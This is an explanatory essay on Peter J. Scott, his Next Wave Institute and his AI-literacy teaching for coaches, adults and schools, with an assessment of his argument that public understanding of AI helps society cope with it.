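# Peter J. Scott, the Next Wave Institute and AI education for teachers and the public

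## Peter Scott and the Next Wave Institute

Peter J. Scott is a British-born computer scientist, business coach, author and podcast host who lives on Vancouver Island in British Columbia. After a career with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the California centre that builds and flies robotic spacecraft, he began teaching people outside the technology industry about artificial intelligence (AI). He founded the Next Wave Institute, which has trained coaches to help their clients through technological change. He has also taught continuing-education courses for two Canadian universities and advises schools.

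Most public information about Scott comes from short biographies on the websites of universities, conferences, speaker agencies and podcasts, and many of these share whole sentences. The biography on Lopez Research's October 2022 podcast page, *Peter Scott On Challenges and Opportunities with AI*, is almost identical to the one on Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts. Scott probably supplied the text to both. Nothing suggests that the shared facts are wrong, but the biographies may all repeat Scott's own account, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

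TeachOnline.ca's *An Interview with Peter Scott* features a different Peter Scott, a professor who heads the Commonwealth of Learning and once directed the Open University's Knowledge Media Institute, which specializes in AI and education.

### From spacecraft navigation to coaching

Scott earned a master's degree in computer science at Cambridge, then moved to California to work at JPL. He started in the navigation section, which steers spacecraft toward targets a billion miles away, according to *Peter Scott*, his instructor biography at Simon Fraser University. According to an older biography on SpeakerHub, he later moved to computing infrastructure, where he worked on enterprise architecture (the overall design of an organization's computer systems) and cybersecurity. He also wrote technical books for open-source programmers. In 2007 he helped create a convention that drew more than 700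 people for the centenary of the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein.

None of these accounts mentions research on AI. Scott came to AI as a computing engineer with an interest in people, and he has been modest about his NASA years. In choice Magazine's *Futureproofing*, a podcast interview for professional coaches, the host credited him with "helping land spacecraft on Mars" and asked whether the guests were rocket scientists. Scott distinguished real rocket scientists from "the rest of us".

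The biographies differ on how long Scott worked at JPL and whether he ever left. Lopez Research gives more than thirty years. Conversations on Applied AI's *What AI Means for Your Life, Your Work and Your World*, another podcast page, gives sixteen. According to the podcast AI and the Future of Work, Scott left NASA and changed careers because raising children had made him think about what AI might do to their future. But according to Simon Fraser University, he still works for JPL under contract, and Squirro's *Artificial Intelligence and You* states that he has worked there "ever since" the move to California.

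SpeakerHub gives the most specific version, describing Scott as "an employee and contractor for over thirty years". If he left the staff after sixteen years and carried on as a contractor, most of the accounts could be true at once. This is a guess, because no biography gives the dates he joined the staff, left it or began contract work.

As well as working in engineering, Scott trained as a coach. Coaches help clients set goals and work through obstacles, mostly by asking questions, but don't treat illness as a therapist would. SpeakerHub lists a certificate from the International Coaching Federation (ICF), the profession's largest membership body, and another in neuro-linguistic programming, a method of communication and personal change, from the method's co-founder, John Grinder. ICF Los Angeles' *Week of Events* (2022) lists Scott as an Associate Certified Coach (ACC), the first of the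 federation's three credential levels.

### The books, the podcast and some terms

Scott began talking about AI in 2012 and published his first book on it, *Crisis of Control: How Artificial SuperIntelligences May Destroy or Save the Human Race*, in 2017. He told Yip in *Bringing the world of AI to everyone* (2025), a University of Victoria profile, that he did so "to organize my thinking". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to SpeakerHub, Scott argues in the book that advancing technology will either greatly help or gravely harm humanity, depending on how people act now.

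The second book, *Artificial Intelligence and You*, came out in July 2022. According to its subtitle, it explains what AI means for the reader's life, work and world, whereas the first book was about the fate of the species. Both books came out before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and gave the general public access to a large language model. A large language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. By repeating that prediction, it can write an answer, an essay or a computer program. A likely continuation is not always true, so the model can also produce a hallucination, which is a false statement presented as fact.

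Scott teaches AI literacy, the knowledge and skills a non-specialist needs to understand, use and judge AI systems. Digital Moment's *Building AI Literacy Together*, a draft framework for Canadian schools, divides AI literacy into seven competencies, including knowing how AI works, checking what a system produces, protecting personal data, using AI ethically and looking after one's well-being online.

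The podcast, also called *Artificial Intelligence and You*, is the easiest part of Scott's work to verify because its episodes are dated. Scott (2020) released the first on 22 June 2020 and promised guests "from neuroscientists to science fiction authors". The second featured Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. Michael Wooldridge, who headed computer science at Oxford, appeared the following February. TuneIn's *Artificial Intelligence and You* (2025) lists episode 281 on 3 November 2025, exactly 280 weeks after the first, so Scott appears to have released an episode every week for more than five years. The audience was small for much of that time. Lopez Research put it at more than 1,000 listeners when the show had passed its hundredth episode.

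### The 2020 appearance at Westminster

Nearly every biography of Scott mentions an appearance before British parliamentarians, but the descriptions differ. According to Simon Fraser University's biography, in February 2020 he "spoke before an all-party parliamentary group" in the House of Lords on the future of AI. choice Magazine describes him as "testifying before a British Parliamentary group". UVic Continuing Studies' *Peter Scott*, the University of Victoria's instructor page, has him testifying before "a British parliamentary committee", and FETC's *Peter Scott*, a speaker page for an American education technology conference, has him speaking "to Britain's House of Lords".

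The distinction between an all-party parliamentary group and a select committee matters because only the committee has official status. An all-party group is an informal association of members of both Houses who share an interest in a subject. A select committee is appointed by the House and can call for witnesses and papers, and Parliament publishes the evidence it takes. Speaking to an all-party group in a room at the House of Lords is also different from addressing the House of Lords.

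Simon Fraser University's wording is the most precise, and what is known of the group supports it. The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence called its sessions "Evidence Meetings", and Big Innovation Centre's *Corporate Decision-making and Investment* (2020), a brief from the group's session that May, thanks the speakers "for their evidence". A speaker at such a meeting could say in good faith that he had testified. "Committee" looks like a mistake someone made later while shortening the text.

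The group did meet in the Lords that February. In *ARG-tech at the Lords* (2020), a blog post dated 10 February and signed only "chris", a research group reported that one of its members was giving evidence there that day on how far off human-level AI was. This may have been Scott's session too, but the post does not mention him, and none of the biographies cites minutes or a transcript. Scott also had a possible link to the group through Katie King, who sat on the group's task force, as Scott (2021) noted when King came on the podcast. By the end of 2020 Scott was a partner in AI in Business, a consultancy King ran, but it is unknown whether King had anything to do with the invitation.

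### What the Next Wave Institute is

The Institute grew out of a partnership between Scott and Pierre Dussault, two engineers who had become coaches. Dussault had spent 18 years in telecommunications and five in civil engineering before becoming a management consultant and coach. Around 2018 he came across an article Scott had submitted to a coaching magazine, saw that they were working on the same subject, and got in touch. By the time of the choice Magazine interview, the two had run workshops for business leaders in Los Angeles and had begun to train coaches. Scott gave their web address in the interview as nextwaveinstitute.org.

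That interview is the fullest public account of what the Institute did. Scott described an ICF-accredited course that gave coaches about 18 hours of continuing education credit, which coaches use to renew their credentials. He and Dussault had also spoken to about ten ICF chapters, several of which let them record testimonials. The course and the talks used two models the pair had devised, one for organizations and one for individuals, to prepare people to adapt to disruption, meaning rapid technological change they did not choose.

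The founders themselves reported the count of ten chapters and the warm reception. Event calendars confirm part of this. ICF Los Angeles hosted Scott and Dussault for a 90-minute class on 3 March 2022. ICF Austin's *Monthly Meeting* (2022) announced a session on 23 August, free to members and $20 for everyone else. The listings don't mention the Institute. They open with the same paragraph, so the pair probably took one talk from chapter to chapter.

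Accreditation does not mean the ICF vouches for the teaching. The ICF published *Coaching for Disruption* (Scott, 2021), a ten-minute recording on why coaches should learn about AI, with a notice that publication did not imply endorsement of the speaker's products or services. These sources contain neither an independent evaluation of the course nor the number of coaches who completed it.

The founding date is also missing, but it can be narrowed down. Scott gave the Institute's web address in the choice Magazine interview and mentioned a forthcoming book, which dates the interview to before July 2022. The Institute's name does not appear in earlier material, including his SpeakerHub biography, the 2021 recording for the ICF and the first podcast episode, where he spoke only of teaching "with partners around the world". The Institute therefore existed by the first half of 2022 and may not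 have been much older, although a short biography could easily have omitted it.

The Institute's legal form is unknown. The descriptions do not identify it as a charity, a society or a company, and they list no staff, board, premises or accounts. Its name and .org address suggest a non-profit body, but anyone can register a .org address. Only Scott has the title of founder. Dussault shared the website and the training, but his own biographies do not mention a post at the Institute. On this evidence, it was a small venture, perhaps only a name for the work Scott and Dussault did together. An entry in a company or society register could change this conclusion.

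Sources describe the Institute's purpose either broadly or narrowly. Lopez Research calls it "an international educational organization" that teaches people to understand AI and to use it to do well amid technological disruption. *Peter Scott*, a profile by the booking agency eSpeakers, has almost the same sentence. Simon Fraser University's biography does too, except that it says the organization is "training coaches" to do these things. The broad version may have come first. It was in use by October 2022, while the Simon Fraser biography credits the podcast with over 160 episodes, a number it reached in July 2023.

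The narrow version fits the evidence better, because every activity that the sources tie to the Institute, or to Scott and Dussault as a pair, involves coaches or business leaders. The other teaching that might suggest a broad "educational organization" took place outside the Institute. The university courses belong to the universities, and Simon Fraser lists Scott's help for schools separately from the Institute, as something he does himself. "International" is fair in a modest sense, since two Canadians were teaching American coaches over video calls.

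### The Centre for AI in Canadian Learning

FETC gives Scott a different title, founder of the Centre for AI in Canadian Learning. Its undated page refers to a talk released in July 2023, so it must have been written after that. The page does not mention the Next Wave Institute or explain what the Centre does, who else belongs to it, when Scott founded it or whether it is a separate legal entity.

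The name suggests a focus on schools, and Scott's work has moved in that direction. FETC describes him as helping schools adapt their governance, curricula and teaching methods to AI, though it attributes this work to him, not the Centre. Episode 281 of the podcast continued a run of episodes on AI in education, which the show notes called "pivotal to the future of the human race". Yip reported in December 2025 that Scott's work was "expanding into high schools", where he was training teachers and students together.

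The Centre may plausibly be a new name for Scott's work with schools, while the Institute was the name for his work with coaches, in which case both could exist together. It is equally possible that Scott has let the Institute lapse, since most of the dated evidence of its activity is from 2022. No source confirms either explanation. Scott may also choose the title that suits his audience, and a body that trains business coaches has little relevance to a conference for school administrators. Yip's profile, the most recent dated account of Scott's work, mentions neither organization and describes him as an "AI expert and UVic Continuing Studies instructor".

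## What Scott teaches coaches, adults, teachers and students

The Next Wave Institute covers only Scott's training of coaches. He advised businesses as a self-employed consultant. The University of Victoria (UVic) and Simon Fraser University offer his courses for adults, and it is unclear which organization backs his newer work with schools. Scott's own account of what he told coaches and businesses comes from transcripts of two 2022 interviews. The main sources for the university courses are catalogue pages, which describe what the universities planned to teach, not how the classes went.

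### Coaches

Scott's earliest dated teaching for coaches is his July 2021 recording for the ICF. According to the federation's summary, Scott tells coaches that AI and similar technologies are about to cause "the greatest disruption in history". He sees an opportunity for coaches, because people will need help with threats to "their jobs, their industries, their identities". Identity is the most natural of these subjects for a coach, since someone who has been an accountant for twenty years may need more than retraining if software takes over the work.

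The Institute's course, which Scott taught with Pierre Dussault, went into more detail. Scott told choice Magazine that coaches don't have to learn the technology itself, just as people need to know where the light switch is but don't need to understand electrons. He said coaches should know enough to discuss which jobs AI will compete for and which are safe, and he counted coaching among the safer ones.

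Scott and Dussault's two models, both named with acronyms, are CHANGE for organizations and RIPPLE for individuals. CHANGE begins with understanding technological disruption, and RIPPLE begins with revealing fear. Scott and Dussault wanted a separate model for organizations because a client who adapts will get little support from an employer that is indifferent or hostile to change. They borrowed from agile, which organizes work in short cycles, from lean, which aims to reduce waste, and from Nassim Taleb's idea of antifragility, the capacity to grow stronger under stress.

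Scott also described a "ladder of resilience". At each rung the coach supplies something different to help the client up to the next.

| Where the client is | What the coach supplies |
|---|---|
| Unaware of what is coming | Shock |
| Knows that something is happening, but paralysed | Awareness |
| Afraid | Motivation |
| Wants to change, but lacks the competence | Information |
| Learning and adapting | Feedback |
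| Mastery | Continual practice |

Little of this would surprise a coach, and Scott said so himself, "this is what we do with our clients all the time". He and Dussault added a reason to do it, which was that people and businesses who failed to adapt could become irrelevant or end up out of work.

The first rung can overwhelm people. Scott admitted this risk at ICF chapter meetings, where the pair had only about 90 minutes to present a lot of new information. He wanted people to leave with a sense of agency as well as alarm. But motivation, feedback and practice take longer than an evening, so a chapter talk could probably do little more than shock its audience. The 18-hour course had a better chance of reaching the upper rungs.

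Some of the shock came from numbers, such as Scott's claim to choice Magazine that computers double in power every 18 months and AI systems double in size every three months. The eSpeakers listing for his talk "Coaching for the Artificial Intelligence Revolution" includes the second figure and an unnamed study's forecast that automation will take nearly half of all jobs within 15 years. The growth figures only weakly support such a forecast, because how fast employers hand jobs to AI systems also depends on cost, law, custom and how well the systems do the work.

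Scott's reassurance about coaching is also out of date. In early 2022 he said that AI coaching tools filled a narrow part of the field and were useful as a sounding board at three in the morning. ChatGPT came out later that year, and a client can now discuss almost anything with a general-purpose chatbot. Coaches may still offer something that chatbots can't, but the narrowness of the software is no longer a good reason to think so.

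### Which work to give to AI

Scott gave his advice to businesses in an interview on Conversations on Applied AI, where he spoke as an author and consultant and did not mention the Institute. The host refers to a humanoid robot that Tesla had shown about a week earlier, so the interview took place in October 2022, some weeks before ChatGPT was released.

Scott's advice to businesses depended on what they sell. For companies with an established product, such as a detergent maker or a supermarket chain, he focused on data. Walmart can afford to develop one AI system and use it across the whole company. A smaller rival needs a large body of data that is unique in its industry. If it can't find one, Scott suggested looking for an exit plan, and said its most valuable asset may be its real estate.

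Insurance was Scott's example of an established service. A driver can photograph a damaged car with a phone, and an AI system can assess the damage and settle the claim on the spot. That removes much of the adjuster's job. But adjusters have also spent years dealing with customers, often upset ones, so Scott advised insurers to automate the estimate but keep the adjusters, moving them into roles where that experience counts.

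Companies that disrupt a market with a new product, as Apple did with the iPhone, already have their best asset, the people who thought of it, and can use AI in development and manufacturing. A company with a disruptive new service should exploit being first, and will probably use AI to do it. Scott's example was the business of writing prompts for image generators, where he saw "no competition from anyone else". That advantage didn't last, and within about two years Simon Fraser University was teaching the skill to the general public as part of a $180 course.

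The examples illustrated a general rule. Scott said companies should keep people on work where information is scarce, because people can draw conclusions from very little data, while AI needs hundreds of thousands of data points and preferably millions. The rule was sound for a system that a company trains from scratch to do one thing, but it was already doubtful for large language models, which can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt because they have learned so much from other text. A manager who applied the rule today would keep people on a good deal of work that AI can do. The advice about adjusters holds up better because it rests on what customers want from a person, not on a technical limit.

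### Courses for adults

Scott explains AI to non-specialists with a definition that he admits covers only part of the field. He told Conversations on Applied AI that AI does things a person could do but couldn't write down the steps for. People recognize faces without knowing how, so no programmer could list the rules, but a computer can learn the skill from examples. The definition contradicts the old belief that a computer can only do what someone has programmed it to do.

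For years this sort of explanation took up most of Scott's teaching. According to Yip, his AI literacy courses dealt mainly with what AI is, where it turns up in daily life and what its limits are. UVic Continuing Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and You* fits that description, covering the history of AI, its uses from medicine to self-driving cars, privacy, bias and AI's effects on careers. The university's undated page lists no instructor, but the course is very probably Scott's, because it has the same title as his book and podcast and opens with a comparison to electricity that he often makes.

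ChatGPT changed what learners needed. Many have now tried a chatbot before they arrive, and the newer course, UVic Continuing Studies' *Using Artificial Intelligence for Your Life and Work*, is about using one. It covers language models, image, audio and video generators, and agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. *4 Tips for Using Artificial Intelligence with Confidence*, UVic's summary of a short video by Scott, names him as the course's instructor. When they register, students must either consent to their personal information leaving Canada or arrange something more private, such as an alias. This choice raises one of the ethical questions covered in the course.

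Simon Fraser University's *Using AI in Your Work and Life* has almost the same title and includes a week-by-week outline. The university does not list an instructor for it, but FETC describes Scott as teaching AI literacy for both universities. The course ran online for six Wednesday evenings from 11 September to 16 October, which matches the 2024 calendar. It required no technical experience and used only free tools, and people aged 55 and over got a $50 discount.

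The first week covers what generative AI can and can't do, and how to think about it. The second covers language models, including how to write a good prompt, why hallucinations occur and how to avoid them. Students then make images, followed by charts, speech, music and video. The fifth week is about organizations and how to build a customized app, such as one that answers visitors' questions on a club's website. The last week covers AI's effects on business, education, society and privacy, including deep fakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video of real people). At least half of each two-hour class is spent on demonstrations and participation.

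Scott told Yip that beginners tended to ask the chatbot enormous questions, such as whether God exists, because they thought it could answer everything. He had them start by asking for a chocolate chip cookie recipe. A recipe is a good first request because most people can spot a mistake in it, such as missing flour. Learners then moved on to their own tasks. One generated knitting patterns, another planned her wedding and a third built a website for a bowling club.

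Scott therefore teaches personal use first, then practical work and common errors, and leaves most of the wider ethical questions until the end. This order probably keeps nervous beginners from dropping out, but anyone who misses the final week of the Simon Fraser course misses most of the discussion of harm. The university also promises rather a lot when it says that students will learn to "avoid hallucinations". Good prompts and careful checking make hallucinations less common and less damaging, but no prompt rules them out. Only certificate students write an essay, so the university has little way of knowing whether the others can spot a false answer.

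### The chatbot as a completer of patterns

Scott's teaching for adults centres on the idea that a chatbot answering a question is "completing a pattern", as he told Yip, rather than reasoning as a person would. He teaches this partly to explain how the technology works and partly to make it less intimidating, since people who understand it feel more competent using it.

An example, which is not Scott's and uses invented probabilities, shows what he means. Suppose a language model has written "The capital of Australia is" and must choose the next word. Based on its training text, it gives Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 7% and everything else 3%. It will be right nine times in ten if it picks words in proportion to those probabilities, and every time if it always picks the most likely word.

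Suppose someone asks when the public library opened in Ashby Falls, a made-up small town. The model was trained on thousands of sentences about libraries opening but none about this one, so it has learned that the answer should be a year but has almost no information about which year. It might assign a probability of 12% to 1912, 10% to 1908, 8% to 1965, 65% to other years combined, and 5% to a phrase such as "I don't know". Picking answers in proportion to these probabilities, it will name a year 95 times in 100. If the library opened in 1965, 87 of those 100 answers will be false.

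The error can then grow. Once the model has written "1912", it becomes quite likely to add that Andrew Carnegie paid for the building, because Carnegie paid for many libraries in those years. The resulting sentence is fluent and sounds as sure as the true one about Canberra. This is a hallucination, and the model produced it in the same way as the true sentence.

This is very useful for a beginner because it explains why a chatbot can be right about Australia and wrong about the local library in the same confident tone. It also shows the learner where to be careful, which is with obscure names, dates, quotations and references. And it suggests a remedy. If the user pastes the library's history into the prompt, the correct year, 1965, becomes by far the most likely continuation.

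Scott had used images to teach an earlier version of the lesson. He told Conversations on Applied AI that AI systems got human results without processing things as humans do. A system could identify a dog mainly from something in the background, he said, and a little added noise, meaningless to a person, could make it mistake a poodle for an ostrich. A program that had mastered the video game Breakout could fail when someone moved the paddle by a few pixels.

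### Where the lesson can mislead

Learners go wrong when they take an explanation of how a chatbot writes as a limit on what it can do. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes a result that shows why. On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved way of transforming a space) on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the trivial ones, into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

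The question had been open until then, so the model had no established answer to repeat. A learner who took "it completes patterns" to mean "it can only rearrange what people have already said" would have called such a result impossible.

The library example leaves out much that helps to explain the new result. After teaching a model to imitate text, developers train it further by rewarding correct answers, which changes the probabilities, and they let it write out long stretches of working before it answers. The model still produces its output piece by piece, but to give a high probability to the next correct line of a new proof, it has to somehow keep track of what follows from what. Whether that counts as reasoning depends partly on what we mean by the word. Scott's statement that the system doesn't reason "the way that we do" is consistent with the new result, but many students will remember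 only that it doesn't reason, which is much harder to defend.

A model can check a proof step by step and discard attempts that fail, but it can't work out when a library opened by reasoning alone. Without the record, it can only guess or say that it doesn't know. The same kind of system can therefore settle a famous problem and invent a benefactor for a small-town library. Scott's lesson explains the invention well but is a poor guide to what AI will be able to do.

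This matters more because Scott uses the lesson to build confidence. If learners lose their fear because they believe the machine can't really think, each new result weakens the belief that keeps them calm. They may check dates carefully and still be unprepared for a system that does the hardest part of their job.

In the 2022 interview, Scott said that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had thought chess required thinking, but realized it didn't when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Scott added that AI kept doing things that people had expected to need human-level general intelligence. He could teach this story alongside the cookie recipe as a correction, to warn students against treating each new achievement as proof that the task was easy all along.

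### Teachers and students

In 2022, before he had a programme for schools, Scott told Conversations on Applied AI that Finland taught AI from grade one and China from kindergarten. He said he didn't know what the Finnish curriculum looked like, "but I know how I would do it". He compared using AI to driving a car or searching with Google, and said children should have the skill by the time they leave school, even though AI would have changed by then.

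In December 2025, Yip reported a plan to train high school teachers and students together, in a shared framework built on the AI competency standards of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Joint training is unusual because teachers normally learn a subject before they teach it. With AI, however, some students will already have more practice than their teachers, while the teachers know more about judging work and setting limits. Scott says that innovation in AI and education "now starts with students", and describes teachers as the front line in finding the right answers for them.

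UNESCO launched two AI competency frameworks, one for teachers and one for students, at its Digital Learning Week in 2024, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *UNESCO AI competency Framework for Students and Teachers*. Each is a grid of subjects and levels. University of Southampton's *Where do I start?* lists five subjects and three levels for teachers, making 15 competencies. Miao and Shiohira's *AI Competency Framework for Students* sets out four subjects and three levels, making 12.

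| | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects in both | Human-centred mindset; ethics of AI; AI foundations and applications | Human-centred mindset; ethics of AI; AI techniques and applications |
| Subjects in one only | AI pedagogy; AI for professional learning | AI system design |
| Levels | Acquire, deepen, create | Understand, apply, create |

Teachers take on more responsibility at each level. The University of Southampton explains that, in the ethics of AI, a teacher at the first level knows the main issues and principles, and one at the second uses AI safely and responsibly. At the third, the teacher might write ethical rules with students or colleagues. Writing rules with students suits Scott's plan well, because it needs teachers and students to work together.

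Scott knows the teachers' framework through one of the people who wrote it, Mutlu Cukurova, whom he interviewed in two parts on Artificial Intelligence and You. Cukurova is a professor of learning and artificial intelligence at University College London who studies how people and AI can complement each other in education. The first part, *Mutlu Cukurova, AI in Education Expert, part 1* (2025), went out on 20 January, a little over ten months before Yip's report. According to the show notes, they discussed the framework and how to use it, which classroom skills AI affects, and the ethical problems that language models raise in developing countries. The second part covered tutoring software, the differences between human and machine intelligence, and how the framework helps teachers use language models. The interviews may well have shaped the schools plan, though Scott hasn't said so in published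 accounts of the plan. Cukurova did not co-write the students' framework, so the interviews are most relevant to the teachers' half.

This lesson, based on the library example, illustrates how the two grids could work together, though it comes from neither Scott nor UNESCO. The teacher and students first complete unfinished sentences and count how often their answers match, which introduces next-word prediction. This falls under AI techniques and applications at the "understand" level for students, and under AI foundations and applications at the "acquire" level for the teacher. They then ask a chatbot for the history of their school and check each statement against the school's records. This moves the teacher and students up a level, from knowing how the system works to using it with care. Finally, they agree on a rule about which chatbot answers students must check before using them in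 homework, which is ethics at the "create" level for everyone.

Even so, the lesson covers only three of the 12 student competencies, and none of those in AI system design. A full programme has to do much more. The Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British computing education charity, developed its Experience AI lessons with Google DeepMind and reports in *Experience AI at UNESCO's Digital Learning Week* that they cover ten of the 12. Students build their own AI models and evaluate the output, and teachers without a technical background get lesson plans, videos, worksheets and slides. The foundation mapped the lessons to the competencies itself, at a high level, so the count shows breadth rather than how well students learn, but it gives schools something specific to check. Yip's account of Scott's plan contains no such mapping.

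The Raspberry Pi Foundation also tells teachers to avoid language that makes AI sound human, because it gives young people the wrong idea of how the systems work. Scott's pattern-completion lesson has the same purpose, but his public talks describe AI in human terms. In one talk listed by eSpeakers, he compares humanity's meeting with AI to a blind date with either the person of one's dreams or a narcissist. He also calls AI "the electrification of thinking". Such images work on a conference audience, but in a classroom they would undo some of what the lesson is meant to teach.

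No school is documented as having taken part in Scott's programme. Yip names no school, district or start date, and describes the work as an area Scott is expanding into. The lack of records is weak evidence that no school has joined, since a small pilot might appear only in a school newsletter or a district's minutes.

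## Scott's case for educating the public about AI

Scott's plan for schools follows from a view he has held through several changes of audience, that people cope better with AI when they understand it. In his documented interviews, he doesn't make the stronger claim that society can't manage the risks of AI unless the public understands it, which would make AI literacy a matter of safety. The claim is also missing from the published descriptions of his books and talks. Scott wrote a book about superintelligence and went on to teach beginners, but that isn't enough evidence to attribute the claim to him. The books themselves may go further than their descriptions.

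### What Scott says about understanding and control

Scott comes closest to the stronger claim in his 2025 interview with Yip. He calls AI a change as big as the industrial revolution but "10 or 50 times faster", and adds that "the only way to keep up is to understand it". This makes understanding necessary for keeping up with AI, but people could keep up with a dangerous technology without making it safer.

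In 2022, Scott told Conversations on Applied AI that a successful future with AI required technology and human development to come together. He was borrowing from C. P. Snow, the British scientist and novelist who warned of a gulf between the sciences and the humanities. When the host asked about this partnership, Scott talked about researchers, many of whom now combine machine learning with neuroscience, philosophy or ethics, but he didn't mention teaching the public.

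Scott spoke at greater length about agency, the sense of having some control over where a technology is taking you. He said people feel fragile because changes they don't understand keep pushing them into the unknown. He defined exploration as "when you visit the unknown" and disruption as "when the unknown visits you". The heads of technology companies don't know what is coming either, he said, but they enjoy being surprised by it. He compared them to the driver of a car, and the public to the passengers in the back, who are the most afraid.

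Scott said that much of his work was about helping people feel "like they have some control", some way to affect the outcome, or some understanding of where the car is going. Understanding is different from control, since a passenger who knows where the car is going may feel calmer but still can't steer it.

In BRINK News' *How to Stop Being Scared of AI and Learn to Love It*, Scott says that fear of AI "might be justified, but it's not productive". He wants people to do something more useful with that fear.

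### The argument in steps

This argument for educating the public is reconstructed from remarks Scott made in different years and to different audiences.

1. AI is changing society faster than earlier technologies did.
2. People who don't understand the change feel like passengers.
3. Understanding AI gives them back some sense of agency.
4. People with agency can adapt to AI and influence how it is used.
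5. If enough people do this, society will manage the risks of AI better.

Scott says something close to each of the first three. He supports the fourth mainly through his advice on adapting, though he also expects teachers to have some influence. In 2025 he called them the "front line" in developing the right answers, which implies that they will do more than adapt, but he doesn't explain what those answers are or who would have to accept them.

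The added fifth step turns a case for helping individuals into a case for public safety, but even then the case is that education is helpful but not essential.

### From superintelligence to knitting patterns

The urgency of Scott's case comes from the warnings in *Crisis of Control*. *Peter I Scott*, a programme page for the radio network that broadcasts The 'X' Zone, describes the book as exploring "existential threats facing humanity" and says few people are prepared for what is coming. Like Scott's talk for coaches, the page forecasts that automation will take nearly half of all jobs, but unlike the talk it gives a source, the Oxford Martin School, a research centre at Oxford University. It says people will need "adaptive strategies" to survive and offers chess as a model, claiming that a human paired with a computer plays best.

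Learning to work with AI may save someone's career, but it is a strange remedy for an existential threat because it would do little to stop a superintelligence that had escaped human control. The chess example is also outdated, because the best programs now gain little or nothing from a human partner.

In the notes to the first episode of his podcast in 2020, Scott connected the book to his teaching. He wrote that AI was "quietly reshaping the workplace" and preparing the ground for social and economic upheaval. He gave this as his reason for writing *Crisis of Control* and for giving a TEDx talk, "How to Save Us From Being Left Behind By AI". He added that he taught people to prepare for the coming disruptions and make use of them. The book is about the fate of the human species, but by then, at least, he was presenting it as a response to upheaval at work.

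The emphasis later shifted. In 2022 Scott called human-level general intelligence "an unknown distance off", and his business advice was mostly about data, jobs and customers. By 2025 Yip was writing about knitting patterns and a bowling club's website, and the podcast covered academic integrity, including students who cheat with AI and students whom detection software wrongly flags.

However, the change is smaller than the two book titles suggest. When Scott discussed *Crisis of Control* on Jim Blasingame's small-business programme, the discussion already covered AI's effects on work and hiring as well as how "existentially dangerous" it could be. Yip's profile also came from a university marketing department, which had little reason to dwell on human extinction. Scott may still hold his earlier fears but talk about them less to people taking a beginners' course.

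Scott's mission, according to his biography on Qwoted, is to help people "understand, use, and advance AI for the betterment of all". He was never simply an opponent of the technology, and someone whose main worry was losing control of it would probably hesitate to ask the public to advance it.

### Does understanding give people control?

The claim about speed is plausible but vague. Historians often date the industrial revolution from about 1760 to 1840. A change ten times faster would take eight years, and one fifty times faster would take about 19 months. A school system could do a good deal in eight years but might not finish revising a curriculum in 19 months. Scott offers no measure for deciding between the two speeds. AI also advances at different speeds in different fields, as he recognized in 2022 when he said that fully self-driving cars looked further away than ever despite billions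 of dollars of investment.

A more serious problem is that people can feel in control without having control. A course on image recognition might make the insurance adjuster from Scott's advice to businesses less afraid of the software that assesses damaged cars, but her employer will still decide whether to buy it. If she loses her job anyway, the course will have given her little more than a feeling of agency.

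The Internet Governance Project, which studies internet policy, makes a related distinction between individual control and public policy. Individuals try to control their own affairs, but their success depends on what other people do, while public policy is a collective attempt to influence the whole system. People can also become less frightened of AI without the risk changing. *Are the robots taking over?*, a 2024 paper on how people perceive AI, likewise treats reducing the sense of threat as something to do alongside risk management.

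Scott replies, with good reason, that people who feel helpless rarely try to change anything. The adjuster who understands what the software does badly can argue for a job dealing with upset customers, and she can ask her union or legislator for rules on automated claims. Confidence gets her to use the influence she has. But she also has to know what that influence is, and a course on prompts and image generators won't necessarily teach her that.

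### Who needs to understand AI, and how much?

Skill with a chatbot is also a poor substitute for knowledge of AI risk. Someone can become very good at using a language model for recipes, spreadsheets and wedding plans without learning how a company decides that a new model is safe to release, or what a regulator could do if the company got it wrong. The tasks beginners practise have even less to do with superintelligence.

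Voters don't need a technical education. Most people have sensible opinions about food safety without knowing much chemistry. But voters do need to know what can go wrong with AI, who is responsible and whether anyone independent checks. Scott's lesson on hallucinations helps with the first. The other two would need lessons on companies, law and government.

Laboratories and governments can also act without waiting for the public to learn about AI. A laboratory can test a model and decide not to release it. In Canada, according to the public affairs magazine Policy Options (2026), Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission to administer rules on which digital services are safe for children, and would explicitly cover AI chatbots. Parliament could pass the bill without first educating Canadians about AI. Similarly, airline passengers rely on aviation rules, though few could explain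 how a plane flies.

The best reply is that regulation settles only some of the questions about AI. A commission could restrict a chatbot, but it wouldn't decide whether a grade 9 class should write its essays by hand. Teachers make that kind of decision, employers make similar ones, and voters choose the people who write the laws. They will all choose badly if they don't know what AI systems can do.

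Phil McRae of the Alberta Teachers' Association told Brookings, an American think tank, that teachers in Alberta accept narrow uses of AI but are deeply concerned about systems that seem human. Their position is more informed than simply being for or against AI, because it depends on knowing that AI systems differ.

The American Federation of Teachers, a union with 1.8 million members, went further in 2025 by helping to found an AI training academy with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Education International's *United States* (2025) described the academy as an attempt to put teachers "in the driver's seat". Less than a year later, the union's president, Randi Weingarten, called for restrictions on AI tools aimed at students, along with more research and teacher training on safety and privacy (Sparks, 2026).

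The academy may not have caused the change of position, but the episode shows that people can support training in AI and still want much less AI in classrooms. Weingarten could get a hearing because she spoke for a very large organization. A single teacher, however confident, would not have the same influence.

These replies support a modest version of Scott's case: public understanding can improve the rules for AI and how people use it, especially where decisions are local. The replies don't show that society must educate the public before it can manage the risks. For the most advanced systems, the decisions of a few companies and governments probably matter more than public understanding.

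### Canada's National AI Literacy Initiative

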